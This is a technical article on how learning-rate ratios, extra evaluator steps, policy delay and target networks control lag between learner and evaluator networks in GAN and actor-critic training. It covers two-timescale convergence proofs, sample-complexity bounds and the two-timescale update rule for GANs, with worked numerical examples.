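# Timescale separation and lagged evaluators in GAN and actor-critic training

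## What it means for a learned evaluator to keep up with the model it trains

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One produces artificial data, such as pictures of faces, and the other estimates whether a given item is artificial or real. Actor-critic learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more numerical reward. It also uses two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward those actions will bring.

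In both GAN and actor-critic training, one network, the learner, improves using scores from another, the evaluator, which is still learning itself. Each update to the learner also changes what the evaluator should output. A GAN's classifier trained on the generator's earlier images may misjudge the current ones, and a critic's forecast of future reward depends on what the actor will do next. The relative speed of the two networks therefore matters, and practitioners control it with separate learning rates, extra evaluator updates, delayed actor updates, and slowly averaged copies of a network. Comparing these methods requires defining what it means for an evaluator to keep up.

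### Generator and discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN. The generator G, which is the learner, receives a vector of random noise z and turns it into a sample G(z). The discriminator D, the evaluator, receives either a real sample x from a dataset or one of the generator's samples, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. A single quantity governs both networks:

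V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real samples and the second is over noise. Discriminator updates raise V, and generator updates lower it.

The generator never receives a real picture, and it learns about real pictures only through the discriminator's current gradient at the generator's own samples. The chain rule gives the generator's update by multiplying the derivative of the discriminator's output with respect to each pixel by the derivative of that pixel with respect to the generator's weights, then summing over pixels. The discriminator's weights stay fixed during this step.

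That slope can be too flat to be useful early in training, when a discriminator can reject a poor generator's samples with high confidence and log(1 − D(G(z))) barely changes whatever the generator does. Goodfellow and colleagues instead trained the generator to maximise log D(G(z)), which keeps the same fixed point and gives much stronger gradients at the start.

### Actor and critic

At each step the actor receives a state s (for a walking robot, its joint angles and velocities) and outputs an action a (torques on the joints). The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′. Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The critic estimates the return for one particular actor, either from the state alone, written V(s), or from the state and action together, written Q(s, a).

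A critic can train its actor in two ways. One, also used in GANs, is to pass the gradient through the critic to the actor. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) used this method in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, in their algorithm DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). DDPG multiplies the gradient of Q with respect to the action by the gradient of the action with respect to the actor's weights.

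In the other route the critic supplies only a number that weights the update. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the simplest version:

θ ← θ + α ∇log π(a|s) · δ

Here θ stands for the actor's weights, α for its learning rate and π(a|s) for the probability of choosing action a in state s. The gradient of log π points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The number δ estimates how much better than average the action turned out, so the update makes the action more likely when δ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

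Weighting is also used in adversarial training on text, because words are discrete choices and the gradient of the discriminator's score cannot pass back through them to the generator's parameters. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains small language models to imitate the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, using a discriminator's score for each answer as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same setup.

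The effect of an evaluator's error depends partly on how the learner uses the evaluator. If the gradient passes through the evaluator, an error in its slope sends the learner in a wrong direction. If the evaluator only weights the update, an error in its value gives a step of the wrong size or sign. Pfau and Vinyals (2016) point out in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* that when an algorithm scores actions by the returns they earned and subtracts the critic's estimate only to reduce noise, the actor's gradient stays unbiased however poor the estimate.

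### Bootstrapping

A critic could learn by waiting for an episode to end and fitting its estimate to the rewards that came in (the Monte Carlo method). Most of the algorithms discussed here bootstrap instead: they train the critic towards a target that contains its own prediction for the next state. The gap between target and current estimate is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

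The critic moves V(s) a fraction of the way along δ, and the simple actor update above uses the same δ as its weight.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the critic's value estimates are 6 for state A and 10 for state B. In A, the actor takes an action that gives a reward of 1 and leads to B. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the TD error δ is 10 − 6 = 4. With a critic learning rate of 0.1, V(A) rises from 6 to 6.4, and the actor's update makes the action more likely.

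Now suppose the actor has recently changed what it does in B, so that B is worth only 5, but the critic still has V(B) = 10. The correct target was 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which gives δ = −0.5, so the action should have become slightly less likely. The stale value at B reversed the sign of the actor's update. If the same step repeats often enough while V(B) stays at 10, V(A) settles at 10 instead of 5.5, so nine-tenths of the error at B spreads to A.

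Discriminators do not have this problem, because a discriminator trains on real data with labels that are correct however bad the discriminator is, whereas a critic trains on rewards plus its own predictions. This is the difference that matters in the correspondence Pfau and Vinyals drew between GANs and actor-critic methods. They describe a reinforcement learning problem in which the action sets every pixel of an image, the environment then randomly shows either that image or a real one, and the reward is 1 for a real image and 0 otherwise. An actor-critic method on this problem becomes a GAN after a few adjustments, chiefly that the actor must not see the state and the critic must use the GAN's classification loss.

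### The best response and the tracking error

Hold the learner fixed and train the evaluator to completion. The result is the best-response evaluator for that learner. For GANs, Goodfellow and colleagues derived it in closed form:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Here p_data is the density of real samples at x and p_g the density of generated ones. If a generator produces a certain kind of picture as often as it occurs in the data, the discriminator's best response is 1/2. If the generator then produces that picture three times as often, the best response falls to 1/4, and a discriminator that still outputs 1/2 scores the picture too high.

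A critic's best response to an actor with weights θ is the set of weights w*(θ) that minimises the average squared gap between the critic's estimates and the returns that actor collects. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) study proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method, in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. They define the critic's tracking error as ‖w − w*(θ)‖², the squared distance between its current weights w and the weights it would have after full training against the current actor. Xu, Wang and Liang (2020) earlier analysed the expected value of this squared distance for a simpler, linear critic in *Non-asymptotic Convergence Analysis of Two Time-scale (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms*.

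The distance between the evaluator's weights and the optimal weights w* is mainly useful in theory. Different weights can compute the same function, so this distance can be large even when the scores agree. Su and colleagues deal with that by singling out one minimiser and assuming that the loss is well behaved around it, and they say that their guarantees do not cover neural-network PPO in general. In practice nobody knows w*, so people usually compare a critic's estimates with returns measured in the environment.

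An evaluator with zero tracking error can still give wrong scores. Its best response is only the best its network can do, and a network too simple to represent the true values will be wrong even at its optimum. Su and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the fully trained critic reproduces the true values. Xu and colleagues include it in one of their results as a separate approximation error, which does not shrink as training goes on.

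Tracking error has two sources: the evaluator has not finished learning, and the learner has moved the target in the meantime. *A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020) shows that sampling noise accounts for most of the critic's error when the actor moves much more slowly than the critic, and that the actor's drift does otherwise. Goodfellow and colleagues relied on the same condition when they alternated k discriminator steps with one generator step, writing that the discriminator stays near its best response "so long as G changes slowly enough". Training the discriminator fully at every round would have taken too much computation and overfitted a finite dataset. They used k = 1, which takes the least computation. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) cites later GANs with k = 5 and k = 2, and states that a small k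 is sound only if a small change in the generator produces a small change in the best-response discriminator. It adds that it is unclear what counts as a small change to a neural network.

A fixed schedule may not be enough for exact tracking. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) argues that the discriminator cannot stay optimal on the training data with equal learning rates and a constant number of discriminator steps per generator step. It also argues against insisting on optimality, because a perfect discriminator gives the generator no usable gradient. Keeping up is therefore a matter of degree, and the lowest possible tracking error is not obviously the goal, at least for GANs.

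### Exploitation

Exploitation occurs when the learner's score from the evaluator rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. Detecting it requires a measure from outside the training loop, such as the return an actor actually collects in the environment or an independent measure of a generator's realism and variety. Tracking error measures only the gap between the evaluator and a better-trained version of itself.

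Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that if the generator trains too long without updates to the discriminator, the generator can map many different noise vectors to the same output, which the outdated discriminator still rates highly. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) describes a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action, the actor's update makes that action more likely, and the next update reinforces it.

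Chi and colleagues produced the effect on purpose. In one run, they trained a discriminator on the outputs of a fixed student model, froze the discriminator, and then trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments), far from the teacher's style. In the other run, the discriminator kept training alongside the student, and the problem did not appear over thousands of steps. The comparison covers only the two extremes, so it does not show how fast an evaluator has to learn to avoid the problem.

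Neither condition implies the other. An evaluator can be fully trained and still exploitable if it is wrong in places that the learner can reach. A stale evaluator can be harmless for a while if its gradients still point in the right direction.

### Two kinds of lag

The terms "slow" and "delayed" are used for two different kinds of lag in an evaluator. In grading lag, the evaluator whose output enters the learner's update is out of date relative to the learner. In target lag, that evaluator is current, and only the copy that supplies its training targets is old.

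In TD3 (Twin Delayed DDPG), the algorithm of Fujimoto and colleagues, the actor follows the gradient of the current critic. The targets for training that critic come from target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the critics and the actor. DDPG works the same way, so neither algorithm trains its actor with an old critic.

Target lag can still cause grading lag indirectly. In the numerical example, suppose the current critic has corrected B from 10 to 5 while the target copy still holds 10. The actor now gets sound grades in B, but the critic's value for A is still moving towards 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so grades in A stay wrong until the copy catches up. Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledged that target networks delay the spread of value estimates, but judged that the gain in stability greatly outweighed this. The trade-off doesn't arise in a GAN, because the discriminator's targets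 are labels. Pfau and Vinyals accordingly list target networks as not applicable to GANs.

The remaining method is to give the two networks separate learning rates. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) proposed this for GANs in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They reasoned that a generator that changes too fast keeps pushing the discriminator into new regions before the generator can use what the discriminator has learned.

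| Schedule | What slows down | Relative to what | Resulting lag | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learning rates | The learner's step size | The evaluator's step size | Grading lag, usually smaller than at equal rates | Heusel and colleagues |
| Several evaluator steps per learner step | The learner's update count | The evaluator's update count | Grading lag, smaller as the number of steps grows | Goodfellow and colleagues (general algorithm) |
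| Policy delay | The actor's update count | The critic's update count | Smaller grading lag; longer target lag if the target copies wait too | Fujimoto and colleagues |
| Target network | The copy that supplies training targets | The current critic and actor | Target lag, with grading lag only indirectly | Lillicrap and colleagues |
| Frozen evaluator | The evaluator, which stops altogether | The learner | Grading lag that tends to grow as the learner moves away | Chi and colleagues (comparison run) |

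Extra evaluator steps and policy delay can set the same ratio of updates, but extra steps add evaluator updates, while policy delay cuts actor updates. A GAN with k = 5 runs five discriminator updates per generator update. TD3 keeps its critics at one update per environment step and updates the actor less often, which limits how long the delay can be before the actor trains too little. TD3 also refreshes its target networks only when it updates the actor, so a longer delay reduces grading lag but increases target lag.

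## What the two-timescale convergence proofs assume

The idea that an evaluator should learn faster than its learner is older than GANs. *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (Borkar, 1997) analysed pairs of coupled updates that run at different speeds, and *The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation* (Borkar and Konda, 1997) treated actor-critic learning as such a pair. Stochastic approximation means improving an estimate through many small steps whose directions are right only on average. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, is one example. Most convergence proofs for actor-critic methods build on Borkar's scheme, and Heusel and colleagues applied it to GANs. *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Vidyasagar, 2026) revisits the scheme using martingale theory. A martingale is a random sequence whose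 next value equals the current one on average.

### Borkar's theorem

Write θ for the learner's weights and w for the evaluator's. At update n the learner takes a step of size a(n) and the evaluator a step of size b(n):

θ(n+1) = θ(n) + a(n) [g(w(n), θ(n)) + noise]

w(n+1) = w(n) + b(n) [h(w(n), θ(n)) + noise]

Here g and h are the average directions of the two updates, and the noise has mean zero given the past. The standard form of the theorem has four conditions.

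The first assumption is about the step sizes, a(n) and b(n). Each sequence must sum to infinity, so that the weights can travel any distance, and its squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of the noise eventually vanishes. The ratio a(n)/b(n) must also go to zero.

The second condition requires that, with the learner fixed at any θ, the evaluator's average update lead it from every starting point to the same solution, w*(θ), the best response from the previous section. This solution must also be Lipschitz continuous in θ, meaning that when the learner moves some distance, w*(θ) moves by at most a constant multiple of that distance.

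Third, replacing w with w*(θ) in the learner's update, so that the learner always has a fully trained evaluator, must give an equation with a stable solution θ*. Finally, both sets of weights must stay bounded. Under these assumptions, θ(n) converges to θ* and w(n) to w*(θ*) with probability one.

The ratio's effect is easier to see if we measure time by the sum of step sizes instead of the number of updates. If the learner's rate is 0.001 and the evaluator's is 0.01, 100 updates advance the evaluator by 1 unit of time and the learner by only 0.1, so the evaluator trains against a nearly still learner. Over 1,000 updates, the learner advances by 1 and the evaluator by 10. If the evaluator's gap to w*(θ) shrinks at a rate equal to the gap, about e⁻¹⁰ of it, or 0.005%, would then remain, so the learner trains against a nearly finished evaluator. Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic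 or Critic-Actor?*, call the actor "quasi-static" and the critic "quasi-equilibrated". When a(n)/b(n) goes to zero, both approximations become exact in the limit. Borkar's proof describes that limit with a singular differential equation, in which the fast variable's speed becomes infinite and w jumps straight to w*(θ).

The theorem does not specify how quickly the ratio of slow to fast step sizes must vanish. Bhatnagar and colleagues list 1/(n+1) for the slow network and log(n+2)/(n+2) for the fast one as an admissible pair. With this pair, the fast step size is only about 14 times the slow one after a million updates and 21 times after a billion.

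Other conditions are harder to meet in deep learning. A constant learning rate violates the requirement that the squared learning rates have a finite sum, so the theorem does not cover training at fixed rates, whatever their ratio. A neural network also has no single w*(θ) unless the analyst picks one, as Su and colleagues do. Practitioners who cite the theorem to justify a tenfold difference in learning rates are relying on its intuition, which partly carries over, as a one-dimensional example shows.

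### What a fixed ratio leaves behind

Suppose the evaluator has a single weight. At each update it closes a fraction b of its error, and then the learner's step moves the target by a. If e is the tracking error, then

e(n+1) = (1 − b) e(n) + a

The error stops changing when b·e = a, so it settles at a/b, which depends only on the rate ratio ρ = b/a. With a = 0.001 and b = 0.01 the final error is 0.1, and at equal rates it is 1. Starting from zero, the error in the first case reaches 0.063 after 100 updates and 0.099 after 500. If both rates are divided by ten, the final error is still 0.1, but the error takes about ten times as long to get there.

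This picture leaves out two constants that *A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods*, by Wu and colleagues, includes. The first, L, is how far the best-response critic moves when the actor moves by one unit. The second, λ, is how strongly the critic's average update pulls it towards the best response. With them, the settled error becomes (L·a)/(λ·b). If L is 1, a critic with λ = 0.1 that learns ten times faster than the actor has an error of 1, the same as a critic with λ = 1 that learns at the actor's rate. A rate ratio that works on one problem may therefore fail on another.

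Noise is the other omission, and it limits how fast the evaluator should be. Let each evaluator update carry random noise of variance 1 before multiplication by b. The average squared error is then roughly (a/b)² + b/2, where the first term comes from the moving target and the second from the noise. For a = 0.001:

| Evaluator rate b | Rate ratio ρ | Squared error from drift | Squared error from noise | Total |
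|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.0005 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 0.016 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The best evaluator rate here is about 0.016, and raising it to 0.1 makes the total four times worse. More generally, the best rate b is proportional to a^(2/3), a relation that also appears in the proven rates below.

### The part of the value function that matters

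Even a critic with no tracking error can estimate the true values incorrectly. *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Konda and Tsitsiklis, 2003) shows that these errors are harmless for one kind of actor if the critic estimates a particular part of the value function correctly.

The proofs start from a standard formula for the gradient of the actor's average performance. The gradient is the average of Q(s, a)ψ(s, a) over the states and actions the actor visits, where ψ(s, a) is the gradient of the log-probability of action a in state s with respect to the actor's weights. Q may have millions of entries, one for each state-action pair, but the gradient depends on Q only through its average product with each component of ψ, and ψ has one component per actor weight. The critic can therefore replace Q with its projection, the linear combination of those components that best fits Q, without changing the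 gradient.

For example, suppose a state has three actions worth 5, 20 and 3. The actor has a single weight, which raises the score of the first action, lowers that of the third by the same amount and leaves the second unchanged. When the weight is zero, the actions are equally likely, ψ is 1, 0 and −1 for the three actions, and the true gradient is (5 − 3)/3 = 2/3. A critic restricted to multiples of ψ fits these values best with the estimates 1, 0 and −1. It undervalues the second action by 20 but still gives the correct gradient, (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

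Researchers call features of this kind compatible. They depend on the actor, so they must change as it learns. Once the weight in the example is no longer zero, ψ for the second action is no longer zero either, and that action's value starts to matter. Konda and Tsitsiklis therefore recompute the critic's features at every step. They also let the critic use more features than the actor needs, because the components of ψ can come close to zero or nearly duplicate each other, which makes the projection numerically unstable.

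Their step-size condition is stronger than Borkar's because it requires the ratio a(n)/b(n), raised to some positive power, to have a finite sum over n. A ratio that falls like n^(−0.2) satisfies this condition, since its sixth power has a finite sum. The logarithmic pair from Bhatnagar and colleagues does not, because no positive power of 1/log n has a finite sum.

The guarantee depends on whether the critic bootstraps. When the critic learns from complete observed returns (TD(1)), the actor's gradient repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero, with probability one. When the critic bootstraps (TD(λ) with λ below 1), the gradient is guaranteed to fall repeatedly below a chosen threshold only if λ is close enough to 1 for that threshold. This λ sets how much the critic relies on observed rewards versus its own predictions, and is unrelated to the λ in the tracking example. Neither result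 rules out the gradient growing again in between, and a zero gradient can occur at a mediocre policy as well as a good one.

The argument covers actors that use the critic's output as a weight. It does not extend to DDPG, because a critic could get the projection right but the slope of Q wrong. Later analyses often drop compatible features and accept an error term instead. Wu and colleagues allow any fixed linear features, and their bound on the actor's gradient contains a term proportional to the critic's approximation error.

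### Convergence at a fixed ratio

In *A Convergent Online Single Time Scale Actor Critic Algorithm* (Di Castro and Meir, 2010), the critic's step is a constant multiple of the actor's, so the ratio of their step sizes does not go to zero. Both use the same temporal-difference error. Di Castro and Meir were interested in whether the brain might use something like actor-critic learning, and found it hard to justify two very different timescales within one anatomical structure.

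They proved that the size of the actor's gradient repeatedly falls to or below

B₁/Γ_w + B₂/Γ_η + B₃·ε_app

Γ_w is the critic's rate ratio, called ρ in the tracking example, and Γ_η is the same ratio for a running estimate of the average reward. ε_app is the error of the best critic that the chosen features allow, and the three B's are constants that depend on the problem. The learner thus keeps returning to a neighbourhood of a local maximum, but may leave it between visits. The first term has the form of the a/b error, so doubling the critic's relative speed halves it, while the last term does not depend on speed. Di Castro and Meir add that a larger ratio raises the variance of the algorithm and that their bounds are too loose for practical use.

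They also compared their algorithm with an earlier two-timescale method by Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues on three small, randomly generated problems, averaging 100 runs of each. The single-timescale version improved faster at the start on all three, and finished higher on two and lower on the third.

That comparison is weaker evidence about vanishing ratios than it seems. For the smallest problem, with 30 states and 4 actions, the published step-size formulas make the two-timescale critic 10 times as fast as its actor at the start, about 6 times after 70,000 steps and about 16 times after 4 million. In effect, the experiment compared a ratio of 1 with a ratio of around 10, and part of the single-timescale algorithm's early advantage presumably came from its larger actor steps. Di Castro and Meir suggested combining the two approaches, with a fast actor first and a growing separation later.

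Their result leaves a permanent error because the constants in it do not shrink as the actor settles, just as the target in the tracking example drifts by a for ever. A real learner slows down near a stationary point, where its gradient is zero, and so does the evaluator's target. Let G be the size of the learner's update direction, so that the tracking error settles at L(a/b)G. (I leave λ at 1.) The evaluator's error in turn distorts the learner's direction, by c units for each unit of error, which makes G at most g + c·e, where g is the true gradient. Putting the two together gives

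e ≤ L(a/b)·g / (1 − cL·a/b)

as long as cL·a/b is below 1. The error is then proportional to the true gradient, and the two can vanish together at a fixed ratio. With c = L = 1 and a ratio of 10, the error is at most 0.11 times the gradient. At equal rates the denominator is zero and the argument gives nothing. This is a sketch and not a proof, but it makes plain why a constant ratio can be enough, and why the constant it needs depends on the problem.

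### How many samples the proofs require

Convergence in the limit gives no indication of how long training takes. Finite-time analyses do, usually by counting the samples an algorithm needs before the squared size of the actor's gradient falls below some ε. Wu and colleagues bound that quantity after t updates by a sum of terms. With a = t^(−σ) and b = t^(−ν), and leaving out logarithms and the approximation error, the terms that matter are:

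- 1/(t·a), which is large when the actor's steps are too small for it to get anywhere
- b, the noise in the critic
- (a/b)², the drift of the critic's target

The last two terms are those of the tracking example. Making all three equal gives σ = 3/5 and ν = 2/5, so each falls like t^(−2/5), and reaching ε takes about ε^(−2.5) samples. With these exponents, b equals a^(2/3). If the actor's and critic's rates start out equal, the critic's is about 16 times the actor's after a million updates.

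Wu and colleagues compare this with earlier "decoupled" analyses by Kumar and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues, both from 2019, in which the critic starts from scratch before every actor update. At the other extreme, single-timescale methods keep the ratio of the step sizes fixed. Panda and Bhatnagar (2026), in *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm*, report that Chen and Zhao proved a rate of ε^(−2) for such a method in 2023. The sketch above suggests the same rate. If the drift vanishes along with the gradient, only 1/(t·a) and b remain. Because b is a constant multiple of a, the two terms balance when both fall like t^(−1/2).

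| What the critic does between actor updates | Samples needed | Extra cost of halving ε | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts again and fits fresh data | ε^(−4) | 16 times | Kumar and colleagues; Qiu and colleagues |
| Continues, at a rate that pulls away from the actor's | ε^(−2.5) | 5.7 times | Wu and colleagues |
| Continues, at a fixed multiple of the actor's rate | ε^(−2) | 4 times | Chen and Zhao |

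Under these bounds, a growing timescale separation requires more samples because it slows the actor to suppress a drift that may shrink on its own. These are upper bounds, however, so a worse one may only reflect a cruder proof. Wu and colleagues give a simpler explanation for needing fewer samples than the decoupled methods: restarting the critic discards what it learned about a policy that has barely changed.

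Proofs of such rates rely on several assumptions. Wu and colleagues use a linear critic, whose pull towards its best response must stay above a fixed minimum for every policy the actor could adopt. Under every such policy, the influence of the environment's starting state must also decay at a geometric rate. The policy must change smoothly with its weights, and the algorithm clips the critic's weights to a bounded region. Together these conditions imply that w*(θ) is Lipschitz, which Borkar's theorem assumes. No comparable result is available for a deep critic whose features change during training.

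Two papers from September 2026 give sharper results for slowly vanishing ratios. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Borkar and Moulines, 2026) confines the learner's weights to a bounded region and bounds the tracking error at each update with high probability. It assumes that the evaluator's average update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two weight settings closer together by a fixed factor, but doesn't assume this of the learner. When the learner's step falls like 1/n and the evaluator's like n^(−2/3), the tracking error falls like n^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor. The tracking example gives the same exponent, since a/b and the typical size of the noise, the square root of b, are both n^(−1/3).

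In one actor-critic algorithm, the critic's error falls like n^(−1/2) times a logarithm, even though its step is only a logarithmic factor larger than the actor's, which would suggest an error that shrinks as slowly as 1/log n. The faster rate depends on constraining the actor's weights to a box. The best policies the actor can represent lie on one face of the box, the update pushes the weights firmly against that face, and the critic's best response is the same everywhere on it, so the critic's target stops moving once the weights get there. The guarantee is relative to the best policy inside the box, and it would not carry over to an actor that keeps changing.

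Panda and Bhatnagar instead prove that after some step n₀, the actor enters a region around the optimum and, with high probability, never leaves. The region's radius shrinks like the fourth root of n₀, so halving it requires n₀ to be 16 times larger. They assume that performance is a strongly concave function of the actor's weights, which means it has a single peak and at least some minimum curvature everywhere, whereas Wu and colleagues allow any number of peaks. Reinforcement learning problems rarely meet this condition. In Panda and Bhatnagar's experiments on three small environments, the actor's weights approach a reference point, but that point came from running the same algorithm for longer, so the experiments can't show that it is optimal.

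### When the critic is the slow one

All of these proofs put the critic on a faster timescale than the actor or on the same one. Bhatnagar and colleagues reversed the timescales, so that the ratio of the critic's step size to the actor's goes to zero, and proved that the algorithm still converges.

The two orders correspond to two classical ways of solving a decision problem whose rules are known. Policy iteration fixes a policy, works out its value in full, improves the policy against those values and repeats. A fast critic with a slow actor imitates this. Value iteration never evaluates a policy in full. It keeps a table of value estimates and moves each entry towards the best value obtainable in one step according to the table itself. In terms of rewards, the update is

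V(s) ← V(s) + b [max over actions of (average r + γV(s′)) − V(s)]

A fast actor performs the maximisation. The critic changes so slowly that the actor settles on the action with the highest estimated value in each state. The critic then moves towards the value of that action, rather than tracking the value of a given policy. The pair converges to within any chosen distance of the optimal values, provided that the limit on the actor's weights is large enough.

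The proof is for the tabular case, with a separate entry for each state and each state-action pair. It also requires the algorithm to keep updating every entry at a rate that does not fall toward zero. This second condition matters because an actor that maximises against a slow critic will pick whichever action the critic overrates. The scheme recovers because the algorithm keeps correcting the values of every state, including those that the overrated action leads to.

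In grid-world experiments with five runs of 100 million steps each, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that neither order of timescales was clearly better. In three of the five tabular settings, the slow critic's final values were clearly more accurate (an error of 17.6 against 79.3 in one setting), and in the other two the errors were nearly equal. Average rewards differed by less than 1% throughout, so the more accurate values hardly improved behaviour. With neural networks, the two orders performed about equally well.

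The conventional order has one theoretical advantage. While the actor is nearly still, the critic's update is essentially linear, and linear critics have well-understood guarantees. The maximisation in the reversed order makes the update nonlinear, which is also why Q-learning, which learns values by maximising directly, can be unstable with linear features. Bhatnagar and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears once the critic is a neural network. *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (2024) extends the reversed scheme to a linear critic and derives a better sample complexity for it than for the two-timescale actor-critic.

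Actor-critic learning can converge without a fast critic. In the tabular case, either the actor or the critic can be the slower learner, as long as the other stays close to its best response, and the single-timescale results suggest that some problems don't need even this condition. Either order works because policy iteration and value iteration converge to the same optimal values. In a GAN, the two orders have no such shared solution, and a generator that fully converges against a nearly fixed discriminator risks the collapse that Goodfellow and colleagues warned about.

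## The two-timescale update rule for GANs

Heusel and colleagues applied Borkar's scheme to GANs, with the discriminator as the fast network and the generator as the slow one. They called the result the two-timescale update rule, or TTUR. One iteration works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of m real samples and m generated ones.
2. Compute the gradient of the discriminator's loss and move its weights w with learning rate b(n).
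3. Compute the gradient of the generator's loss and move its weights θ with learning rate a(n).

The rule changes ordinary GAN training only by letting the learning rates a and b differ. The two losses need not be exact opposites, so the rule also covers generators that maximise log D(G(z)). Heusel and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions (A1 to A5), the weights converge with probability one to what they call a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can improve by a small change to its own weights. The next section examines whether that name fits.

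### The five assumptions in practice

**A1** requires the gradients to be Lipschitz continuous in the weights. Networks built from ReLU units violate this, because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Heusel and colleagues recommend smooth activation functions such as ELU, but practice has gone the other way. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that smooth replacements for the leaky ReLU, such as Swish and GELU, worsened the images from their simplified GAN, R3GAN. They therefore kept the leaky ReLU, whose slope also jumps at zero.

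Condition A2, from Borkar, requires the step sizes to shrink and their ratio to go to zero. Heusel and colleagues list a single pair of learning rates for each experiment, and say that in practice they look for rates at which the slow update is small enough for the fast one to converge.

**A3** requires the gradient noise to average to zero and have bounded variance. Random batches satisfy the first condition. The second holds if the gradients stay bounded, as they do in well-behaved runs. In the runs of Huang and colleagues that diverged, the discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded.

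A4 is the most demanding assumption. It requires the discriminator to have the stable, smoothly moving best response of Borkar's theorem, but only locally, so the discriminator need not reach it from every starting point. The guarantee therefore applies only once training is close enough to a good solution.

A small example shows why even the local version is hard to satisfy. Suppose all the real data are at 0, all the generator's samples are at θ, and the discriminator outputs the probability σ(wx), where σ is the logistic function. For any θ other than 0, no finite w is optimal. The discriminator keeps improving as w goes to minus infinity if θ is positive, or to plus infinity if θ is negative, so the direction flips when θ crosses the correct value, 0.

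Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, fixes this, which is why Heusel and colleagues propose it. With a penalty of (μ/2)w², the best response near θ = 0 is about −θ/(2μ), which is finite and changes smoothly. But when the penalty is weak, the best response moves quickly as θ changes. In the notation of the previous section, L is 1/(2μ) and λ is about μ, so the settled tracking error is (a/b)/(2μ²), where a is the distance the generator moves per update. At μ = 0.1 the error is 50 times a/b, and halving the penalty makes it four times larger.

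**A5** requires both sets of weights to stay bounded, which Heusel and colleagues expect the loss or weight decay to ensure. The most visible failure in their experiments was divergence under equal learning rates. Because the theorem assumes bounded weights, it cannot explain why training diverged with one choice of rates and not another.

### The extension to Adam

Borkar's theorem covers plain stochastic gradient steps, but most GANs use Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. It moves each weight by the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. Heusel and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, Adam behaves like a heavy ball rolling over the loss surface f with friction:

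θ″ + a(t)θ′ + ∇f(θ) = 0

Here θ′ is the ball's velocity and a(t) is the friction coefficient. The ball's energy, ½|θ′|² + f(θ), can only fall, at a rate of a(t)|θ′|². The two-timescale argument requires this decrease.

The theorem assumes that the average squared gradient is stationary, meaning that it does not drift during training. It also assumes that the two averaging factors approach 1 as the step size shrinks, so that Adam averages over a longer history of gradients as training proceeds. Finally, it uses the full gradient of one fixed function f, whereas in a GAN each network's loss changes whenever the other network is updated. Standard Adam has constant averaging factors and usually a constant learning rate, so the theorem describes an idealised version of Adam.

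Heusel and colleagues also used the heavy-ball picture to justify preferring Adam. They argued that momentum carries the generator past small minima in which it produces only a few kinds of image, a failure known as mode collapse. They report that Adam considerably reduced collapse on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Huang and colleagues turn momentum off by setting Adam's first averaging factor to 0, because they consider momentum harmful to the dynamics between the two networks. The theorem instead takes the limit as this factor approaches 1.

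### The 2017 experiments

The first demonstration used no neural networks. One variable, x, descends and another, y, ascends on

f(x, y) = (1 + x²)(100 − y²)

whose saddle point is at (0, 0). With a rate of 0.01 for both variables, training fluctuated and diverged. With 0.001 for both, it converged slowly. The fastest run used 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y, and the reverse assignment converged more slowly.

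This example is about steepness and has little to do with tracking. Whatever x is, the best y is 0, and for any y between −10 and 10 the best x is 0, so neither variable's best value moves as the other changes. Near the saddle, the slope in x is about 200x and the slope in y only about 2y in size. A rate of 0.01 therefore multiplies x by 1 − 2 = −1 at each step, so x flips sign without shrinking. In the winning run, the different rates make both variables shrink by 2% per step.

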